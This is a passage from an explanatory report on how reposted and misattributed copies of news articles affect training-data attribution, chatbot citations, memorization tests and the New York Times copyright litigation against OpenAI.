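#### Estimates from a single model

Training hundreds of large models is too expensive, so researchers use *influence functions* to estimate the effect of a document from a model that already exists. The usual score for the influence of training text z on output z′ is

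I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a text. H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. The score is high if training on z would also reduce the loss on z′. Two pages with identical text have identical gradients, so *Tideway*'s page and Marsh's would receive the same score. The estimate can reveal both copies, but it can't show which is the original.

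In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the text from which a model learned a fact. They trained one GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia. They trained another on the same data after removing the sentences that mentioned both parts of selected facts, such as Paris and France, and many that mentioned only one part. They then examined the facts that only the model trained on the full data had learned.

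With the best of three estimation methods, only 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. On another corpus the figure was 35%. The method that was most consistent across all tests gave high ranks to many sentences that named only one part, and very short fragments, such as a city and a date, also scored well. These sentences may have helped the model a little, but they would be poor citations. The researchers trained small models, and only once for each setting, so larger models could give different results.

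Deleting the supporting sentences also reduced accuracy less than one might expect, from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts with enough support in Wikipedia. The filter probably missed some statements of the facts, and the models could sometimes guess an answer from related facts. So if a model still gives the passenger figure after a developer has removed every known copy of Carrow's article, it may have learned the figure from an undetected copy or guessed it.

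### Scoring a group of copies

Since copies can replace each other, it makes sense to measure their effect as a group. The standard shortcut is to add up the documents' individual influence scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that this ignores interactions between documents and can overcount near-duplicates.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for the overlap between each pair of documents. For n identical copies, their formulas simplify to

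increase in loss after removing n copies ≈ na + n²b

decrease in loss after adding n copies ≈ na − n²b

Here a is the ordinary influence score of one copy and b measures the interaction. If a is 10 and b is 1, in arbitrary units, the results are:

| Change | Effect of one copy | Three times that effect | Estimated effect of three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing copies | 11 | 33 | 39 |
| Adding copies | 9 | 27 | 21 |

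Adding up the effects of individual copies underestimates the harm from removing all of them, because when only one is removed, the others make up for much of the loss. It also overestimates the benefit of adding several copies, because each new copy improves the model less than the one before.

Heo and colleagues removed groups of training examples and retrained models for six combinations of dataset and model. Their estimates ranked the effects of these removals much more accurately than simple sums did, but none of the retrained models was a language model. They also used the method to select fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, where it gave the best results on five of seven tasks. That test measured how well the method selects useful data, so it doesn't establish that the method can trace an output to a group of reposts.

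*GRASP* (2026) applies a similar idea to pretraining data. It scores whole subsets and accounts for redundancy between documents. The method scored 100,000 subsets in five seconds and more than doubled the rank correlation that existing methods achieved on individual tasks. A developer could treat Carrow's article and all its known copies as one subset, but a duplicate detector would have to find the copies first.

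A common way to divide the credit for a group score among documents is the *Shapley value*. It is the average change a document makes when added to the training data, taken over every possible order of adding the documents. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) tried this on a small artificial dataset in which the points formed clusters. Points in larger clusters received smaller values, and a point with no neighbours received the highest value. Removing any one point from a cluster with several members had no effect.

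In the calculation with *Tideway*'s page, the reprint and Marsh's page, whichever page arrives first adds 50 points and the other two add nothing. Each has the same chance of arriving first, so each gets a Shapley value of 16.7, and Marsh receives as much credit as *Tideway*. If he posts the article on seven more domains, there are ten copies, eight of them his, and he gets 40 of the 50 points. A developer who paid publishers by Shapley value would reward people for copying. It would be fairer to calculate one value for the whole group and use a provenance record to decide who should receive it.

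### Varying the byline

None of these studies varies the author's name across copies of the same text, so there is no direct measurement of how much a misattributed copy changes a model's answer. An experiment could use 1,000 unpublished articles credited to invented authors. The researchers would plant 64 copies of each in a pretraining corpus, because the 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* model trained on 500 billion tokens clearly retained text at that number. They would randomly assign 200 articles to each of these conditions:

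| Condition | Copies with the right name | Copies with a wrong name | Copies with no name |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly correct | 48 | 16 | 0 |
| Evenly split | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Mostly wrong | 16 | 48 | 0 |
| Mostly unnamed | 16 | 0 | 48 |

After training, the researchers would show the model a passage and compare the probabilities it assigns to the right name, the wrong name, and names from other planted articles. Comparing the last two conditions would show whether a wrong name does more damage than a missing one. With 200 articles per condition, the margin of error for a rate near 50% would be about seven percentage points. If the model simply favoured the name that appeared on the most copies, it would favour the wrong name only in the mostly wrong condition.

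Further versions could use a different wrong name on every copy, move the name from the top of the page to the bottom, or credit some articles to a famous writer. The model might name the famous writer even if few copies do, given how strongly fame affected the AttriBench scores. Researchers could also delete the miscredited copies and retrain the model to see whether it then named the right author. Because they would know which copy of each article was the original, they could also use the corpus to test tracing tools.

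## Copied articles in chatbot answers and in court

A chatbot can reproduce Carrow's words from its training or from a web page it finds while answering. A model never trained on her article can still credit Dan Marsh if the search returns his page, so a wrong citation from a chatbot with live search is weak evidence about its training data.

OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which the company filed in a copyright case, describes how live search works in ChatGPT:

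1. ChatGPT turns the user's question into a search query and adds details such as the place and date.
2. Microsoft's search engine Bing returns links and short snippets of text.
3. ChatGPT decides which pages look relevant and requests them.
4. The software picks out a limited excerpt from each page.
5. The model writes an answer based on the excerpts and links to the sources.

Marsh's page can get into the answer if Bing ranks it above *Tideway*'s. It can also get in at the third step if *Tideway* blocks ChatGPT and Marsh doesn't.

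### Search tools that cite copies

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested ChatGPT's search feature soon after its launch (*How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2024). The researchers took one quotation from each of 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked ChatGPT for the source. They used only quotations for which Google or Bing listed the article in the top three results. ChatGPT's answers were partly or entirely wrong for 153 of the 200 quotations, and only seven responses included a statement that it could not answer accurately.

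Forty of the quotations came from publishers that blocked ChatGPT's search crawler, which could explain some of the errors. But ChatGPT also made mistakes on at least 113 of the other 160.

At least two of the errors involved copies. One quotation came from a New York Times article about an endangered whale species. The Times blocks OpenAI's crawlers, and ChatGPT cited DMS Retail, a site that had republished the whole article without credit. For an MIT Technology Review article, ChatGPT cited Government Technology, which had syndicated it, even though MIT Technology Review allows the crawlers. The DMS Retail copy resembles Marsh's page (b), and the Government Technology copy resembles the newspaper's reprint (a). The Tow Center gave these as examples and did not count how many errors involved copies.

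ChatGPT also gave different answers when asked twice about the same Washington Post quotation, crediting first the New York Times and then the Post. OpenAI called the study an atypical test of its product and complained that the Tow Center had withheld its data.

In February 2025, the Tow Center gave a similar test to eight search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok. The tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which Columbia Journalism Review published that March. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

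Some of the errors again involved copies. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of three of the ten Texas Tribune articles, and the free version of Perplexity cited an unofficial copy of one, although the company had a partnership with the Tribune. USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News reprint of one of the paper's articles. Many other errors did not involve copies, such as the 154 Grok 3 citations that led to error pages.

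These percentages describe products from late 2024 and early 2025. The companies have since replaced the models, so the figures are not error rates for current chatbots. The more recent AttriBench scores are not an updated version of them, because that benchmark tests memory instead of search. The Tow Center also ran each query only once in the second study and warned that another run would probably give different answers.

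DNyuz, a site run from Armenia, copies news articles and sells advertising next to them. Google stopped it from earning money through Google's advertising products after a BuzzFeed News investigation in 2020. In *Amid New York Times Lawsuit, ChatGPT Is Citing Plagiarized Versions* (2024), Dupré found that ChatGPT still regularly cited the site. When she asked about carmakers that sell data on people's driving, ChatGPT based its answer on DNyuz's word-for-word copy of a New York Times investigation. It also cited DNyuz's copies of a Times obituary and several Time magazine articles, and it kept citing the site after she alerted OpenAI.

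The Times's decision to block OpenAI may have made these citations more likely, since ChatGPT could access the copies but not the originals. That explanation fits Time less well, since Time was one of OpenAI's publishing partners. Dupré did not report how many questions she asked, so her examples show that the problem existed but not how common it was.

### The dispute over GPT-4 and the Times

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Exhibit J of its complaint contains 100 examples in which GPT-4 continued a Times article in the same or nearly the same words as the original, often for several paragraphs.

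In a January blog post, OpenAI (2024) replied that the text appeared to come from years-old articles that had "proliferated on multiple third-party websites". It also suggested that the Times had manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts. In a motion to dismiss parts of the case, OpenAI (2024) accused the Times of paying someone to "hack" its products and said the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts.

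The New York Times (2024) called the hacking charge "as irrelevant as it is false". Its lawyers said that the prompts were the first few words or sentences of each article and that the newspaper had to run the test because OpenAI did not disclose its training data.

These descriptions of the prompts are partly compatible, since the first sentences of an article are an excerpt from it. Researchers use the same method, prompted completion, to detect memorization. The number of attempts matters for estimating how often an ordinary user would see such text, but much less for deciding whether GPT-4 had retained the articles, because a model is very unlikely to write several paragraphs of a particular news story by chance. OpenAI also objected that the Times had not disclosed its settings or any hidden instructions to the model, which makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the test.

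The complaint also included four ChatGPT conversations that reproduced parts of articles, two of them with live search. OpenAI pointed to third-party copies in every group:

| Outputs in the complaint | Apparent source of the wording | Copies named by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 continuations by GPT-4 | Training data | Copies of virtually all the articles on several public websites |
| Two conversations without live search | Training data | An anthology of newspaper writing and an article on the food site Eater |
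| Two conversations with live search | Pages fetched during the conversation | DNyuz and a Seattle Times reprint |

The Eater article may be a partial repost. According to its headline, it contains restaurateur Guy Fieri's answers to questions from a Times critic's review, so it probably repeats some of those questions.

The evidence that ChatGPT used a copy is strongest for the two conversations with live search. In one, ChatGPT linked to DNyuz. In the other, its text included the dateline "NEW YORK", which OpenAI's lawyers found on third-party copies such as the Seattle Times reprint but not on the New York Times's own page. For the 100 continuations, OpenAI argued only that copies existed.

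### What the third-party copies would explain

If many sites had copied the articles, the repetition could explain why GPT-4 memorized them, as the injection experiments suggest. But copies found on the web may not have been in GPT-4's training data. Some may have appeared after the crawl, and deduplication may have removed others.

Even then, OpenAI would probably have trained GPT-4 on the Times's own pages too, though it has not published a list of the model's training data. By OpenAI's account, the Times's site was among the 15 largest sources in WebText, the training data for GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an expanded version of WebText and on Common Crawl.

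The Times's own pages can also cause repetition if a crawler saves them many times. Suppose ten crawl snapshots each contain an article on the Times's site and on two other sites, and the developer removes no duplicates. The model then trains on the article 30 times, with ten copies from the Times's site and 20 from the other two. To know whether the model memorized the article because of the outside copies, a researcher would need to know whether it would have done so after training on only the Times's ten.

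Another possible source is the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a research collection of more than 1.8 million articles from January 1987 to June 2007. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), OpenAI obtained this collection under a licence limited to non-commercial education, research and technology development. The corpus can't be the source of the articles in Exhibit J, which date from 2012 and from 2019 to 2021, but it could have contributed to memorization of older articles.

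Third-party copies matter less for deciding who is responsible. A Times spokesperson told Dupré that it made no difference whether an AI company scraped the newspaper's articles itself or got them from a "third-party infringer", a practice the spokesperson called apparent "data laundering". This argument is strong where the other site, like Marsh's, had no right to the text, and is weaker for a licensed reprint only if the licence also covers AI training.

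The main legal question is whether training is *fair use*, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. If it is, OpenAI may not need the Times's permission to train on its articles. Otherwise, OpenAI would need that permission even for copies it got from other sites. A company that collects billions of pages cannot easily tell which ones are unauthorized copies, which may make the copying less blameworthy but does not make it lawful.

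### Rare reproduction in later tests

The case has since grown to include five groups of news publishers and more than 10.8 million articles. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to rule in its favour without a trial, partly because its models rarely reproduce the publishers' text:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim reproductions |
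| The same expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | No reproductions in more than 68,000 outputs |
| The same expert used more than 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 articles | On average, 2.3% of the articles' content |
| The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, with some models that the public cannot use | Partial reproduction of under 2.6% of the articles, with under 4.4% of each extracted on average |

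Twenty-four cases in 20 million conversations is about one in 830,000. This rate measures how often users received copied text, and most users were probably not asking for news articles. It does not measure how much text the models had retained, particularly since OpenAI trains them to refuse requests for such text. The forced tests come closer to measuring memorization. Their percentages are small but can represent many articles. For example, 2.5% of the six million articles that the Times alone has listed would be about 150,000.

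The choice of articles also affects the averages. Two-thirds of the Times's articles in the case are from before 1981, so most of them probably have few copies on the web. If OpenAI is right that copies lead to memorization, the average across this archive should be low, and the rate for recent, widely copied articles could be much higher.

A model with a low extraction rate may also still contain text that wasn't extracted. The Stanford AI Lab tested three methods for making a model unlearn text on 90 memorized sequences. Changing the prompts slightly, or starting them at a different point in the text, increased the memorized output by 10 to 15 tokens, so the methods had hidden some of the text without removing it.

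In its *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), The New York Times asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, arguing that the company had failed to preserve output logs and had violated court orders. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the publishers also accused OpenAI of hiding, for two years, tools that could search its training data for their articles. If such a tool also searched pages from other sites, its counts could replace some of the speculation about copies.

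### Rulings up to late 2026

Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets' OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein relied on the examples of reproduced text in April 2025 when he refused to dismiss the claims of contributory infringement, which alleged that OpenAI was liable for its users' infringement. The publishers later dropped their main theory of contributory infringement because of a Supreme Court decision in another case. In August 2026, Stein refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new claims of contributory infringement, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

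The main copyright claims are still undecided. OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked for rulings without a trial on 4 September, and the US Department of Justice supported OpenAI's fair use defence. The publishers filed their reply to the companies' motions on 23 October. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarizes their argument that OpenAI copied whole articles for the same purpose as the originals, to deliver news to readers. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the publishers were still waiting for a decision at the beginning of November.

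The publishers want an immediate ruling only on articles that closely match text in OpenAI's or Microsoft's possession. According to PPC Land, the Times and the Daily News group count a match if the companies' copy contains at least 80% of an article's three-word sequences and shares one run of 16 words with it. The newspaper's reprint (a) and Marsh's page (b) would easily pass this containment test, but the forum post (c) contains only 298 of the 1,498 three-word sequences in Carrow's article, or about 20%. The publishers propose that a jury consider works below the threshold. Since the test compares wording, a match would not by itself show which site the text came from.

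The case also concerns missing bylines. US law prohibits intentionally removing copyright information, such as an author's name, if the person removing it has reason to know that this will help or hide infringement. The publishers argue that OpenAI designed its extraction software to strip this information. OpenAI replies that the software is designed to extract useful text and omits some bylines as a side effect. A ruling for the publishers could encourage developers to keep bylines, but this would preserve the wrong name on a page like Marsh's.

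OpenAI's separate defence for live search is that publishers gave implied permission by not blocking its browsing software after learning how to do so. That argument is hard to apply to DNyuz, since the Times could block the software from its own site but not from DNyuz's.

Stein has not yet decided whether training on third-party copies of news articles is lawful. The closest rulings, from June 2025, concern books that AI companies downloaded from pirate libraries. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, which he considered thin.

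These decisions suggest that a court may treat how a company obtained a text separately from its use in training. They do not settle the question for reposted articles, because Anthropic and Meta deliberately downloaded from pirate libraries, whereas a general web crawler can collect a scraper's page or a forum excerpt without anybody choosing it. Stein may issue a further ruling on books, because the Authors Guild (2026) and other plaintiffs have asked him to find that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed copyright by pirating books and training on them.

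### Product tests and the effect of copies

If a chatbot credits Carrow's article to Marsh, it may have found Marsh's page in a live search, learned his name in training, or guessed a name that happens to be on the web. Switching off live search rules out only the first explanation. The tester still doesn't know how many copies the model trained on or whose names were on them.

Comparing widely copied articles with others does not solve this, because people also discuss and quote the widely copied ones more often. Comparing an old chatbot with a new one does not solve it either, because the company may have changed the training data, model size, search system and output filters at the same time. If the new version reproduces less text, it may have memorized less or be better at refusing.

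A developer could isolate the effect of the extra copies by retraining the model without them. An outside researcher could try publishing new articles, reposting a random half of them on forums, and testing later models with live search switched off. But the crawler might never visit those forums, or deduplication might delete the posts. If the models then memorized both halves equally well, the researcher could not tell whether the copies had no effect or had never reached the training data.
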